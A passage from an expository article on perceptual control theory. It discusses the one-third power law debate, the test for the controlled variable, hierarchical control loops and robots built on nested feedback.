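where c is a constant. If one bend is eight times as sharp as another, the hand takes it at half the speed. Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, review reports of similar power laws in walking, eye movements and crawling larvae. Researchers usually take the law as a clue to how nerves, muscles and joints produce movement. In 2016 one of them, Alex Gomez-Marin, challenged perceptual control theorists to explain it.

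Marken and the psychologist Dennis Shaffer answered in 2017 that the law is a behavioral illusion. They started from an equation that is true at every point of any smooth curved movement:

log v = −⅓ log κ + ⅓ log D.

D, a measure of *affine velocity*, equals v³κ. Researchers usually estimate the exponent by fitting a line to log v and log κ, leaving D out. Marken and Shaffer argued that the true exponent is always −1/3, and that any other result is a bias caused by omitting D. The law would then follow from the way researchers calculate speed and curvature, and they could learn nothing from it about how organisms move.

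The equation itself is correct, and others had used it before. Pollick and Sapiro (1997), in *Constant affine velocity predicts the 1/3 power law of planar motion perception*, had shown that movement at a constant affine velocity obeys the law. Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues, in *Noise and the two-thirds power law*, had also worked out which exponent the usual method will find:

β = −1/3 + ξ/3,

where ξ is the slope of log D against log κ. If D has no relation to curvature, ξ is 0 and the exponent is −1/3. For a point that travels around an ellipse at constant speed, ξ is 1 and the exponent is 0. The equation is as true of this point as of any other, yet the point does not slow down in the bends. So the equation cannot be the reason that hands do.

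Adding D to the analysis does not help, because D already contains the speed. Substituting v³κ for D reduces the equation to log v = log v, which is why Marken and Shaffer found a perfect fit whenever they included D. The same procedure can produce any exponent. For example, using vκ in place of D would give a "true" exponent of −1.

The critics' mathematics is therefore correct on the main question. Taylor's *Comments on Marken and Shaffer* (2018) disputed the logic of Marken and Shaffer's argument and added that, even if it were right, researchers would still need to find out when and why the law appears. Zago and colleagues objected that the equation is an identity, which every trajectory must satisfy, and that some physical movements, such as planetary orbits, break the law.

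Marken and Shaffer's (2018) reply, *The power law as behavioral illusion*, was right on one technical point, that the formulas for speed and curvature may share the same time derivatives. It also reported a new experiment, in which a person used a mouse to make a cursor trace an ellipse while a hidden disturbance pushed the cursor about. In a typical 30-second trial, the cursor slowed in bends with an exponent close to the usual third (0.3 in size), but the exponent for the mouse was only 0.05. Marken and Shaffer concluded that the law describes the result that the person controls, not the movements that produce it.

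This is a good point about control, and a problem for anyone who reads the law as a direct record of muscle commands. But it counts against Marken and Shaffer's own mathematics. The equation applies to the mouse as much as to the cursor, so if it forced the law on the data, the mouse's movement would have followed the law too. They explain such differences by the nature of the trajectory, but this only restates the question, because a trajectory includes how speed varies along the path.

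Statistical artifacts affect this research, although not in the way Marken and Shaffer proposed. When Maoz and colleagues analyzed random points, they got an exponent of −0.29. Adding about 5 millimeters of noise to a 35-centimeter-long ellipse traced at constant speed also made it appear to obey the law. Fraser and colleagues warn that common smoothing filters can have a similar effect. They report no consensus on where the law comes from, and real exponents vary in size, with about a quarter for larvae and two-thirds for elephants' trunks. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory guided trajectories*, Tyler et al. (2025) found a power of about 1.0 in the tighter curves of complex shapes that people drew from memory without seeing their hands.

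Control theory may still help to explain the law. Marken and Shaffer describe an earlier experiment in which people adjusted a moving spot until its speed looked uniform, and chose settings close to the one-third law. They suggest that people may control affine velocity, or something like it, by keeping it constant. If so, the law would reflect what people control rather than being an illusion. Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, built an arm from layered feedback loops based on Powers's designs. Its curved movements followed the law even though the program did not plan a trajectory. This suggests that the law can arise from the mechanism that produces the movement after all.

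### How far the illusion reaches

Powers's derivation is about the relation between a disturbance and the output that opposes it. Speed and curvature are two features of a single movement, so the derivation would not apply to them even if Marken and Shaffer's algebra had been correct.

Stimulus and response data hide the organism's properties only when loop gain is high. At a gain of 1, a disturbance of 10 units produces an output of −5. An organism twice as sensitive would produce −6.67, a third more, so the response would reveal a good deal about the organism. Responses to fast disturbances are also revealing, because no loop with a delay can cancel such disturbances well. The late responses to a second target jump, which count against continuous control, revealed something about the people tested and came from ordinary stimulus and response data.

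The variable also has to be under control. Powers doubted that an organism's behavior ever leaves its own stimuli unaffected, but an organism can affect a stimulus without controlling it. A person who reads a word aloud from a screen changes what they hear without holding the word on the screen at any reference value. There is then no reference value r to substitute for q, and the person's reading speed and accuracy may be facts about the reader, as they appear to be.

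## How to find out what a system is controlling

To avoid the behavioral illusion, a researcher has to know whether an organism is controlling anything and, if so, what. Just watching it is often not enough. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) gives the example of a fugitive who keeps seeing the same car in the mirror. Its driver may be following or just going the same way. The fugitive can find out by making a few random turns. If the car is still there afterward, its driver is very probably keeping the distance between the two cars small on purpose.

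The turns are disturbances, and the fugitive is carrying out a simple version of the *test for the controlled variable*. A control system cancels disturbances to whatever it controls, so the tester looks for a disturbance that has much less effect than it would without control. Most psychological experiments do the reverse, changing one thing and looking for an effect on another.

### The procedure

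1. Propose a variable that the system may be controlling, and define it precisely enough to measure.
2. Work out how far a particular disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance gently and measure how far the variable really moves.
4. Compare the two. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the system is probably not controlling it, and the tester goes back to step 1. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance.
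5. Check that the system can both sense the variable and affect it. Blocking its view of the variable should put an end to the control.
6. Try other disturbances and rival definitions, and keep the definition that the system protects best.

Suppose a guest at a party seems to keep a certain distance from other people. If the tester steps 30 centimeters closer and the guest stays put, the gap will shrink by 30 centimeters. If the guest steps back and the gap ends up only 3 centimeters smaller, distance is a good candidate for the controlled variable. But the tester's voice also gets louder at close range, and the guest may be controlling loudness instead. Talking more loudly from the same spot would disturb the loudness without disturbing the distance.

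The disturbance should be gentle because every control system has a limited output. A tester who pushes harder than the system can push back will see the variable move and may wrongly conclude that nothing was controlling it. In *To Mix or Not To Mix*, Carey, Huddy and Griffiths (2019) propose an interview version of the test for psychotherapy research, in which a question serves as the disturbance and the interviewer notices whether the person pushes back. They warn that too strong a disturbance would also be ethically questionable and would spoil the interview. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate how far a question should move something like self-respect, so step 2 becomes guesswork. Someone who objects to an unfair remark may be protecting their self-respect or may just want the facts to be right. Most uses of the test so far have been in computer tracking tasks, as Carey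 and colleagues note.

In one of these tasks, Marken used a mouse that moved three figures on a screen at once, while a separate hidden disturbance pushed each figure. He steered one figure along a path he chose, and six observers tried to identify it in 20 trials each. Four did no better than chance (one in three), and the other two were right about 65% of the time. A computer program applied the test by calculating how closely each figure's position followed its disturbance and picking the figure with the clearly lowest correlation. Marken does not report the program's score, so the experiment is better evidence that watching behavior can mislead people than that the test is accurate.

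### Four cursors and one handle

Powers quantified the comparison in his Experiment 5. The screen showed four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The handle moved all four by the same amount, cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and cursors 2 and 4 in the other. The subject picked one cursor and held it steady while the other three wandered.

For each cursor, Powers compared the observed variance, V_obs, with the variance to expect if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated. The variances of unrelated influences add up, so this expected variance, V_exp, is the variance that the handle contributes plus the variance that the disturbance contributes. The *stability factor* is

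S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs).

If the handle and the disturbance each contribute a variance of 50, the cursor should have a variance of 100. S is 0 if the measured variance is also 100. If the measured variance is only 4, S is −4, and the cursor strays a fifth as far as expected. A variance of 1 gives an S of −9. When S is positive, the handle is adding to the effect of the disturbance.

Controlled cursors typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled cursors scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Powers estimated the odds against a cursor scoring as low as the controlled ones without being controlled at between thousands and billions to one. That looks overconfident, because the disturbance swung at most about a dozen times in a one-minute run, so each run provided few independent observations. But the two groups of scores are far enough apart to distinguish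 controlled from uncontrolled cursors without calculating odds.

Powers also checked that the subjects were using what they saw. When he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, they lost control of it. Covering any other cursor had no effect.

In Experiment 6, Powers asked subjects to hold some *other* aspect of the display constant, without saying which. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. They then found that they could, for example, keep cursor 1 level with cursor 4 while both drifted up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line or at a fixed angle. They could not have kept cursor 1 level with cursor 3, because the handle moved both in the same direction and so could not change the gap between them. Powers counted at least 16 aspects that a subject could control, but only one at a time because there was only one handle.

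The tester has to measure the gap between two cursors to detect this kind of control. Even if the subject kept cursors 1 and 4 perfectly level, each would score only about −0.7 on its own, which is within the range for uncontrolled cursors.

The handle always affects all 16 aspects, so the subject must be choosing which one to control, just as subjects chose the cursor's position in Experiment 2. A description of only the equipment and the movements leaves out this choice.

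### Distance or angle?

In a tracking task the controlled variable seems obvious, because the experimenter has asked for it. The person is supposed to keep the cursor level with the target, so researchers generally assume that the person controls the vertical distance between them. Marken tested this assumption. If the cursor and the target move in separate columns, the person could instead control the slope of an imaginary line between them and keep it horizontal. With a vertical distance y and a horizontal separation s, the angle of this line is

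θ = arctan(y/s).

As long as s stays the same, anything that disturbs the distance also disturbs the angle. Changing s affects only the angle, but a person who can't move the columns can't oppose that change, so the usual test does not work. Marken therefore built two versions of the tracking model, one for each variable, and compared them with people.

The versions make different predictions because a wide separation makes the angle smaller. A cursor that is 10 pixels too high is 5.7 degrees off when the columns are 100 pixels apart, but only 0.6 degrees off when they are 980 pixels apart. A wider separation therefore lowers the loop gain and makes tracking less accurate if the system controls the angle, but it should not matter if the system controls the distance.

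Two people, one of them presumably Marken, did ten one-minute runs, with an easy and a difficult target pattern at each of five separations. Their tracking got worse as the separation grew. The angle model accounted for 99% of the variation in their accuracy across separations, and the distance model for 51%.

Marken then improved the distance model by supposing that people cannot see small distances across a wide gap. He gave the model a blind zone and adjusted its width for each separation, which took four extra numbers. The model now matched people's accuracy as well as the angle model, which used one extra number, for random noise. But the angle model still matched their moment-to-moment movements more closely. The distance model tended to stay a constant distance from the target, while people wavered around it.

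The result favors the angle only over the rival models Marken built. A distance model with perception that grew noisier with separation, rather than a blind zone, might waver in much the same way. The formula also fails at a separation of zero, one of the five he used, because the slightest error there makes an angle of 90 degrees.

### Catching a fly ball

Fielders in baseball run to where a fly ball will come down, although all they have to go on is the ball's changing image. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out what they would see. Without air resistance, a ball that stays up for a time T has a height of ½gt(T − t) at time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is u, it is still a horizontal distance u(T − t) from its landing point. Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon, as seen from the landing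 point:

tan α = gt / 2u.

If a fly ball is going to land where the fielder is standing, its image rises at a constant speed. The image speeds up if the ball is going to land behind the fielder and slows down if it is going to land in front. A fielder could therefore get to the right place, without predicting where that is, by running so that the image keeps rising at a constant speed.

Researchers have proposed three main candidates for what fielders control:

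- **Optical acceleration**, which they keep at zero, as in Chapman's analysis.
- **Optical trajectory**, the path of the ball's image, which they keep straight.
- **Optical velocity**, the speed of the image, which they keep as close to zero as they can. This is Marken's own proposal.

Watching ordinary catches does little to show which of these a fielder controls, because controlling one may produce another as a side effect. The ecological psychologist Andrew Wilson (2016), in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory*, points out that Marken's velocity model itself produces straight trajectories.

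The solution was to use objects that fly irregularly. In 2004 the psychologist Dennis Shaffer and his colleagues had dogs chase Frisbees. If the dogs had been controlling the Frisbee's optical trajectory, they would have kept it straight despite the Frisbee's swerves. Video of the catches showed that it was not straight, which ruled out this hypothesis, at least for dogs. Shaffer's group then suggested that the trajectory consists of several straight pieces. This is much harder to test, because enough short straight pieces can approximate any curve.

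Shaffer, Marken and two others later studied people chasing toy helicopters. A model that controlled optical velocity accounted for 93% of the variance in the people's movements, compared with 75% for a model that controlled acceleration. But Marken himself says the question needs more tests with different disturbances, and Wilson still thinks people control the trajectory.

Another useful test would be to watch a fielder who is already in the right place to catch the ball. From there, the ball's image rises at a constant velocity, so a fielder who controls its acceleration has no reason to move, but one who is trying to keep its velocity at zero should start to back away.

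### Rats protecting food

A rat that is eating often has to protect its food from another rat. When the robber moves toward the eater's head, the eater swerves away. Bell and Pellis suggested in *A cybernetic perspective on food protection in rats* that the eater simply keeps a certain distance between its nose and the robber's. According to an older explanation, it calculates the angle of its swerve from such things as how long the food will take to finish.

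Bell and Pellis filmed seven male rats from below in a clear cylinder 40 centimeters across. Each rat faced both a larger and a smaller cagemate, and ate either beans or food pellets, which were about the same size but took different amounts of time to eat. They then measured 250 dodges frame by frame.

The further the robber turned, the further the eater turned (a correlation of .45), but the robber's turn had almost no correlation with the distance between their noses (−.06). The distance was also steadier than the angle of the dodge, with a standard deviation that averaged 31% of its mean, compared with 41% for the angle. The type of food changed the distance at which the eater began to dodge. Bell and Pellis took this to mean that the food changes the reference value, and that the rat does not have to calculate an angle.

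This is the pattern that control of distance would produce, and it comes from something the animals do naturally. It is much weaker than the pattern in tracking tasks, where the correlation between disturbance and output is around .99. In one of the seven rats, the two correlations were .22 and −.21, almost the same size. There is also no expected variance like Powers's to show how much the distance would have varied if the eater's movements had been unrelated to the robber's. Without it, a distance that varies by 31% could reflect loose control or very little control.

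In a 2012 follow-up described in Scientific American's *Cricket Fight Club*, Bell and other colleagues concluded that field crickets protect food by the same rule. Crickets hold food in their jaws and have six legs free to move, so a shared rule would have to be about the result rather than particular movements.

### What the test can miss

A tester can tell which of two variables is controlled only by disturbing one without the other. This can take ingenuity, as with the Frisbees, and it is impossible when the two always rise and fall together. Both then pass the test equally well, just as a thermostat that holds a room at 20°C also holds it at 68°F.

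The tester also has to think of the right variable. Marken notes that a controlled variable is typically a function of several physical ones. The taste of lemonade depends on sugar, acid, oils and water, and no single physical thing corresponds to it. If someone squeezes in more lemon, a cook who is controlling the taste will add sugar. A tester who measures only the sugar will see it change and may conclude that the cook isn't controlling anything.

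Weak control is easy to miss. By Powers's formula, a simple loop scores about −1.2 with a gain of 1 and −0.6 with a gain of one half. In a short run, the tester could not distinguish the weaker loop from no control.

People also change their reference values. Marken gives the example of someone who does not react when the tester is standoffish. They may care about closeness in general but want very little of it with the tester, in which case the coldness causes no error. The tester would have to try being friendly as well.

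People can also see control where there is none. A deep cellar stays at nearly the same temperature all year because the earth around it warms and cools slowly, and a weight on a spring returns to its place after a push. In the comments on Wilson's article, Marken argued that the spring doesn't control anything, because the push moves the weight exactly as far as physics predicts and the weight goes back only when the push stops.

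That is correct if the tester included the spring when working out the prediction. A tester who forgot it would see a stiff spring hold the weight almost still and might mistake this for control. The size of the movement can't reliably distinguish the two, because a steady push also slightly moves the variable in a control loop without an integrating output. Checking for a sensor is more reliable. A person can't keep controlling a cursor once it is covered, but a spring has no sensor to block.

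### Where the candidates come from

Wilson's main objection is to the step of proposing a variable. Ecological psychologists study the patterns in light, sound and touch that inform an animal about its surroundings, such as the steadily rising image of a ball that will land where the fielder is standing. Wilson agrees that behavior depends on closed loops, but he says perceptual control theory does not explain what perceptual information is or how events in the world give rise to it. Modelers can therefore choose any variable that fits their data, and the theory gives them no guidance on how to discover the right one.

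In a 2001 experiment, people turned two flags by hand. They could keep the flags moving symmetrically or in opposition even though their hands were not moving in step. Marken's model, which controls the relative angle of the flags, can do this too. But when people speed up, they often slip from opposition into symmetry, and the model does not. Wilson argues that the model fails to reproduce this slip because it controls the wrong variable. He argues that people judge coordination by the relative direction of movement. A model by his collaborator Geoff Bingham uses this information and does produce the slip.

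Marken replied in the comments that a theory should be judged by how well it accounts for the data, and that the equations of the loop severely constrain his models. He said that the search for controlled variables guides discovery. He also doubted that Bingham's model could keep the flags coordinated while the hands were out of step, but Wilson insisted that it could. Warren Mansell, a clinical psychologist who works with Marken, added that modelers specify the information for each task, and that no general theory could do this in advance for every situation.

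The replies answer the charge that the models can fit any result, since the Frisbee experiment eliminated a popular hypothesis. They do not really answer the charge that the theory fails to suggest which variables to try, because the test can reject a bad candidate only after someone has proposed it. For the fly ball, the candidates came from working out how the ball's image moves, which is the kind of analysis Wilson is asking for.

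## Loops that set the goals of other loops

A fielder has to run to keep the image of a ball steady, and the muscles that do the running have control loops of their own. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches, and a reflex through the spinal cord shortens it again, which kicks the leg forward. The reflex opposes the stretch as any control loop opposes a disturbance. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe the puzzle of how anyone can move if reflexes resist every displacement of a limb.

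In Powers's account, the brain moves a limb by leaving the reflex on and changing its reference value. Switching the reflex off before each movement and on again afterward would need extra machinery. A thermostat turned up from 20°C to 23°C warms the room to 23°C and holds it there. In the same way, when the brain sets a new reference length for a muscle, the reflex itself moves the limb and keeps resisting bumps along the way.

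Researchers outside perceptual control theory have reached much the same answer. *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production* (2025) describes a theory in which the brain sets the threshold of the stretch reflex, the length beyond which a muscle starts to resist stretching. If a muscle is 12 centimeters long and its threshold drops to 11, it contracts until it is close to 11. The whole task uses only two basic commands, one that shifts the balance between opposing muscles and one that tenses both. Lower levels turn these into thresholds for many separate muscles. That two research traditions agree is a good reason to take the idea seriously, at least for muscles.

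### A position loop above a velocity loop

Suppose that a hand is resting 4 centimeters along a ruler and its owner wants it at 10. One loop controls the hand's position x, and its output is the reference value v* for a second loop, which controls the hand's velocity v. If the position loop has a gain of 2 per second, then

v* = 2(10 − x).

The error is 6 centimeters, so the reference velocity is 12 centimeters per second. The velocity loop compares this with the hand's actual velocity and uses the muscles to speed the hand up or slow it down:

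acceleration = 20(v* − v).

The reference velocity falls as the hand gets closer. It is 6 centimeters per second when the hand is at 7 centimeters, and 2 centimeters per second at 9 centimeters. The hand is at about 9.3 centimeters after one second and within a millimeter of 10 centimeters after two. Neither loop calculates a path or when to start braking.

Now suppose something knocks the moving hand and slows it by 5 centimeters per second. The velocity loop restores more than 90% of the lost velocity within a tenth of a second. By then the hand is about 0.2 centimeters behind where it would have been. The velocity loop alone would never make up this distance, because it controls only how fast the hand moves. But the lag adds 0.2 centimeters to the position error, so the position loop raises the reference velocity by 0.4 centimeters per second until the hand has caught up.

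If someone slides the hand back to 7 after it has arrived and then lets go, the position loop brings it back. A velocity loop alone, with a reference value of zero, would leave the hand at 7, since a hand at rest has the right velocity. The position loop has an error of 3 centimeters, so it sets the velocity loop's reference value to 6 centimeters per second.

The position loop has to be slower than the velocity loop because it depends on the hand reaching the velocity it sets. If the velocity loop's gain were 2 instead of 20, the hand would change speed so slowly that it would still be moving fast when the reference velocity reached zero. It would swing out to almost 11 centimeters before coming back. With these two equations, the overshoot disappears only if the velocity loop's gain is at least four times the position loop's. Delays in the nerves require a larger ratio.

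Engineers call this arrangement *cascade control* and use it in motors. Powers's *control hierarchy* extends it to many levels, with many loops at each.

### Perceptions up, references down

In a control hierarchy, each higher perceptual signal is a function of several lower ones, and each higher output adjusts several lower reference values. For example, an arm stretched out roughly level might measure 30 centimeters from shoulder to elbow and another 30 from elbow to hand. Raising the arm one degree at the shoulder lifts the hand by about 1 centimeter, and bending it up one degree at the elbow lifts the hand by about half a centimeter. Two lower loops control the joint angles, and a higher loop combines the two perceived angles into a perception of the hand's height.

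To lift the hand by 6 centimeters, the higher loop could raise both reference angles by 4 degrees. If the elbow jams, the hand ends up 2 centimeters too low. A higher loop with an integrating output then raises the shoulder's reference angle by another 2 degrees, which brings the hand to the right height without the loop needing to detect that the elbow has jammed.

A higher loop is also slower, because its perceptions depend on lower ones and so take longer to form. All the levels still operate at once, just as the parts of a single loop do. The position loop keeps running while the velocity loop is still adjusting.

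This kind of hierarchy differs from a chain of means and ends, though the two are easily confused. In an example from Powers and colleagues, a visitor moves a hand to press a doorbell button, presses the button to ring the bell, and rings the bell so that Aunt Mary will open the door. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on group therapy, has a similar chain, in which a person stays late at work to meet a deadline and meets deadlines to be successful. Anyone can lengthen such a chain by asking "why?" again, or split one link into three. The chain describes how people explain an action, and the brain need not have a separate loop for each link.

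According to *The Take Control Course*, only perceptual control theory holds that the output of each level is the reference value for what the level below should perceive. This distinguishes the theory from those in which higher levels command movements. "Only" is too strong, though, because the theory of reflex thresholds comes close to the same idea.

### The eleven levels

Powers went further and proposed that the brain controls particular *kinds* of perception, in a fixed order:

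| Level | What a loop at this level controls | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intensity | The strength of a signal | How bright a lamp looks |
| 2. Sensation | A quality that several intensities make up | The taste of lemonade |
| 3. Configuration | A shape or arrangement | The curl of the fingers around a cup |
| 4. Transition | Motion or change | How fast the trees go by |
| 5. Event | A short, familiar pattern in time | A knock at the door |
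| 6. Relationship | How things stand to one another | The cup is on the saucer |
| 7. Category | The kind of thing something is | A tree stump counts as a seat |
| 8. Sequence | The order of things | Socks go on before shoes |
| 9. Program | Steps with choices between them | If the sauce is thin, simmer it for longer |
| 10. Principle | A general rule that many programs can serve | Honesty |
| 11. System concept | A whole that principles add up to | Being a good parent |

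A woman who wants to be a good parent may set a high reference value for patience. When her son has a tantrum, the patience loop selects a program, such as waiting until he is calm before talking to him. The program sets reference values for what she says and does, and so on down to the tension in her muscles. Powers and colleagues also count physics as a system concept, with principles such as the conservation of momentum.

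After more than 50 years of revision, they still call the list tentative, especially its top levels. The theory's originators had identified only five levels by 1960. The list came largely from people sorting their own experience into parts. Such introspection is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but someone else might sort the same experience into eight or fifteen levels.

Working models exist mainly for the lower levels. Researchers have modeled loops for force, limb position and speed, and the tracking models control the relationship between the cursor and the target. A few experiments have studied sequences. Researchers have only diagrams and rudimentary models for categories, programs, principles and system concepts.

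Even among the modeled levels, the order is open to question. A hand's position seems to be a configuration and its velocity a transition, so on Powers's list the velocity loop should be above the position loop. In the example of the hand on the ruler, the position loop is above the velocity loop, and control works well. Powers's order could still be right for brains, but control does not require it.

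Perceptual control theory includes three separate claims about nested loops. The most modest is that some loops in a nervous system set the reference values of others. A more specific claim is that the brain has Powers's eleven levels, in his order. The most ambitious is that all behavior, including thought, consists of nested control. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the other two.

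### Two hands and three lines

In 1986, Marken asked six people to control three lines on a screen with two paddles, one in each hand. One paddle moved the left line and the other the middle line, while random disturbances pushed the lines about. The participants had to keep the gap between the left and middle lines equal to the gap between the middle and right lines, and both gaps at 2 centimeters. In all three of Marken's experiments, the correlations between their movements and those of a model with two levels of control loops were close to .99.

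Critics on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, later claimed that Marken's models fit so well only because they had as many adjustable numbers as data points. The critic who worked this out in detail was writing about Marken's model of errors in writing prescriptions, although people have since connected the criticism with the line task. The prescription model had one adjustable speed for each of four kinds of error (the drug, the dosage, the route and everything else), and Marken chose the four speeds to match four observed error rates. Changing one speed could make that kind of error account for almost any share of the total. The model would have matched nearly any four rates, so its good fit was no evidence for it.

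The critic was right about the prescription model, and Marken agreed that it had four adjustable numbers and four data points. He replied that he only wanted to show that a control model *could* produce such rare errors. But the criticism doesn't apply to the line task, where a model with a handful of adjustable numbers had to reproduce the movements of both hands throughout each run. No choice of a few numbers could do that for arbitrary data. Parker and colleagues also tested their models a week later and showed that, at least in tracking, such numbers carry over to new runs.

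The line task has a different weakness, because the correct hand movements depend almost entirely on the disturbances. If the right line is at 10 centimeters, the middle line has to be at 8 and the left line at 6. If a disturbance moves the right line to 11, the others have to be at 9 and 7. As in simple tracking, a close match may therefore just reflect good performance, and a one-level program that did the task well would match too. Marken wrote in the same paper that his result showed a two-level model to be sufficient, not necessary.

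Movements that look coordinated are weak evidence that a higher loop is coordinating them. In the experiments reported in *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, people controlled a cursor in two dimensions. By choosing the disturbances, the experimenter could make a person's hand move along a single line, as if one command governed both dimensions. But a disturbance in one dimension produced no response in the other unless the task linked the two. Two separate loops can produce this pattern if the disturbances they oppose rise and fall together.

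A better test of nesting compares two models that differ only in whether they have a hierarchy. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements* (2026) made this comparison for people who reached for several targets in a row. Only the hierarchical model fit many of their hand paths. This is evidence that the brain organizes movement in levels, but not that it uses Powers's kind of loop, because both models plan movements with *optimal control theory*, which calculates the best movement by a given set of criteria.

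### Shape, motion and sequence

Marken's 1986 paper suggested another test. If higher loops are slower, people should take longer to correct a disturbance to a higher-level perception. Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, argued that the speed limits on trilled notes, spoken sounds and typed letters come from how fast people can perceive such sequences, not produce them. But a trill and a typed word also require different movements, so the difference in speed could still come from the muscles.

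Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, removed this difficulty by having participants use the same movement, a mouse press, to control every type of perception. A figure jumped between four places arranged in a circle on a screen. It was either a circle or a square, it moved clockwise or counterclockwise, and its size changed in the order "small, medium, large" or "small, large, medium". At random times the program reversed one of these three aspects, and pressing the mouse button restored it. In each trial the participant had to maintain just one aspect, either the circle, the clockwise motion, or the "small, medium, large" order. These goals correspond to configuration, transition and sequence on Powers's list.

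Sixteen students took part. Each did the three tasks at four speeds, with each frame lasting 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds. The researchers measured the percentage of time the chosen aspect was in its goal state. They excluded two students who scored below chance (50%) on several trials.

At 50 milliseconds per frame, the remaining 14 students controlled shape better than motion, and motion better than sequence, as Powers's order predicts. Control of motion improved when the frames slowed to 100 milliseconds and again at 200. Control of sequence did not improve significantly until the frames lasted 450 milliseconds, which also fits the predicted order. The movement was always a single button press, so its complexity cannot explain the difference.

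Marken and colleagues also considered whether sequence was harder because it takes more frames to see. They answered that one frame is enough to reveal a change in any of the three aspects. For example, if a medium figure follows a large one, the order has changed. That is correct, but the person has to remember the previous frame to notice a change in sequence, which isn't necessary for shape.

They contrasted their prediction with that of theories in which the brain controls its motor output. They said such theories predict equally good control of all three aspects, because the output is the same. This is unfair to those theories, which don't have to assume that people perceive everything equally fast. People were already known to take longer to identify a sequence of letters than a shape, so almost any theory that includes perception could explain the results.

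The experiment also did not test whether higher loops set the references of lower ones. In the researchers' diagram, higher perceptions depend on lower ones, but all three loops act directly on the button and none sets a reference value for another. The results therefore fit the claim that complex perceptions build on simple ones, but they cover only three of the eleven levels. Those three came out in the predicted order of speed, though a slower perception is not necessarily a higher one. A person could follow a sequence of sizes in a figure that stayed in one place, so perceiving a sequence does not seem to depend on perceiving motion.

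### Reference signals in the brain

Henry Yin's laboratory at Duke University has taken a more direct approach by looking for the reference signals themselves in the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain important for movement. One of their main outputs comes from the substantia nigra pars reticulata, whose neurons fire more or less constantly and change their rate as the animal moves.

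*Beyond reward prediction errors*, a 2015 paper from this laboratory, reported recordings from neurons in freely moving mice and proposed that the output of the basal ganglia is a continuously varying reference signal for body position. Posture stays the same while the firing rate is steady, and when the rate changes, position controllers lower in the brain move the body to match. These controllers can also resist a push without any change in the signal from above. The scheme has the same form as Powers's answer to the reflex puzzle, but places the higher loops in identifiable parts of the brain.

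Work from other groups fits parts of this. In *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded the same output neurons in rats during two tasks, a run of several meters that took about 7 seconds and a forelimb movement of 3 to 10 centimeters that took a fraction of a second. In both tasks, the neurons' firing was mainly related to position and velocity, and the relation was linear. In *Speed encoding in the rat striatum* (2025), 78% of the neurons analyzed in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, followed the speed of rats running in a maze.

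A reference signal and a perceptual signal look almost the same when control is good, because if a loop keeps perceived position close to its reference value, a neuron carrying either signal will fire in step with position. Timing can help distinguish them, since a change in the reference value should come before the movement and a change in the perception should come after it. *Speed encoding in the rat striatum* cites lesion studies and feedback models to argue that the striatum's output must precede changes in speed, as a "velocity reference" would. Gently pushing the animal while it is standing still would be an even better test. A perceptual signal should change with the push, whereas a reference signal from a higher loop should stay the same, at least until that loop reacts.

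Báez-Cordero and colleagues' results also complicate the simplest version of Yin's proposal. The neurons' lowest and highest firing rates matched the range of positions and speeds in each task, so the same rate seems to have stood for a few centimeters in one task and for meters in the other. That should not happen if each rate specified one particular posture; something further down would have to adjust the scale for each task. The recordings are consistent with a nested velocity or position loop but do not yet identify one.

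### Robots with nested loops

Building a robot can show whether nested loops can produce lifelike movement. Barter and Yin (2021), in *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control*, built a four-legged robot whose controller is a network of simple feedback loops, with each higher level setting the reference states of the level below. *Nervous system emulator engine and methods using same*, a patent on a similar design, describes lowest levels that imitate the spinal cord circuits controlling muscle tension and length, and higher levels that control more abstract perceptions.

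Barter and Yin's robot could hold its posture and walk toward a goal over uneven ground despite unpredictable disturbances. It needed no training and did not calculate *inverse kinematics*, the joint angles that would put a foot in a given place. In the arm with the jammed elbow, the loop likewise reached workable angles by reducing the error in the hand's height.

Matić and colleagues used a robot arm to test Powers's own designs, which had previously run only in computer simulations. The arm followed the one-third power law and had two other features of human reaching. Its long movements took about as much time as short ones (*isochrony*), and in straight movements its speed rose and fell smoothly, in a bell-shaped profile.

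Isochrony is an easy test, because the hand on the ruler passes it too. If the hand starts twice as far away, the position loop sets twice the velocity, so the movement takes the same time. The bell-shaped speed profile is more informative, because the hand on the ruler speeds up quickly and then takes much longer to slow down, which makes its profile lopsided.

Matić and colleagues then blocked the arm's wrist, tilted the surface it was writing on, gave it a tool that lengthened its hand, and rotated its visual system. The arm adapted each time without reprogramming, although its cheap parts limited its speed and precision. Nested feedback handles a blocked joint well, for the same reason as in the jammed elbow example. Rotated vision is harder. If the rotation is 60 degrees, half of each correction still goes in the right direction, but beyond 90 degrees a simple loop pushes the hand away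 from the target. Feedback alone could not fix that, so the loop itself would have to change.

A balancing robot shows why it helps for one loop to set another's goal instead of commanding a movement. To roll forward, an upright two-wheeled robot must first lean forward, which it does by briefly driving its wheels backward. If the robot is moving 10 centimeters per second too slowly, the speed loop might set a goal of leaning forward 2 degrees. If the robot is upright, the tilt loop drives the wheels backward until it leans, then forward to keep it from falling over. The speed loop doesn't need to represent the initial backward movement. Powers used five nested loops to simulate the related task of balancing a pole, and others have since built a physical balancing robot on the same principles.

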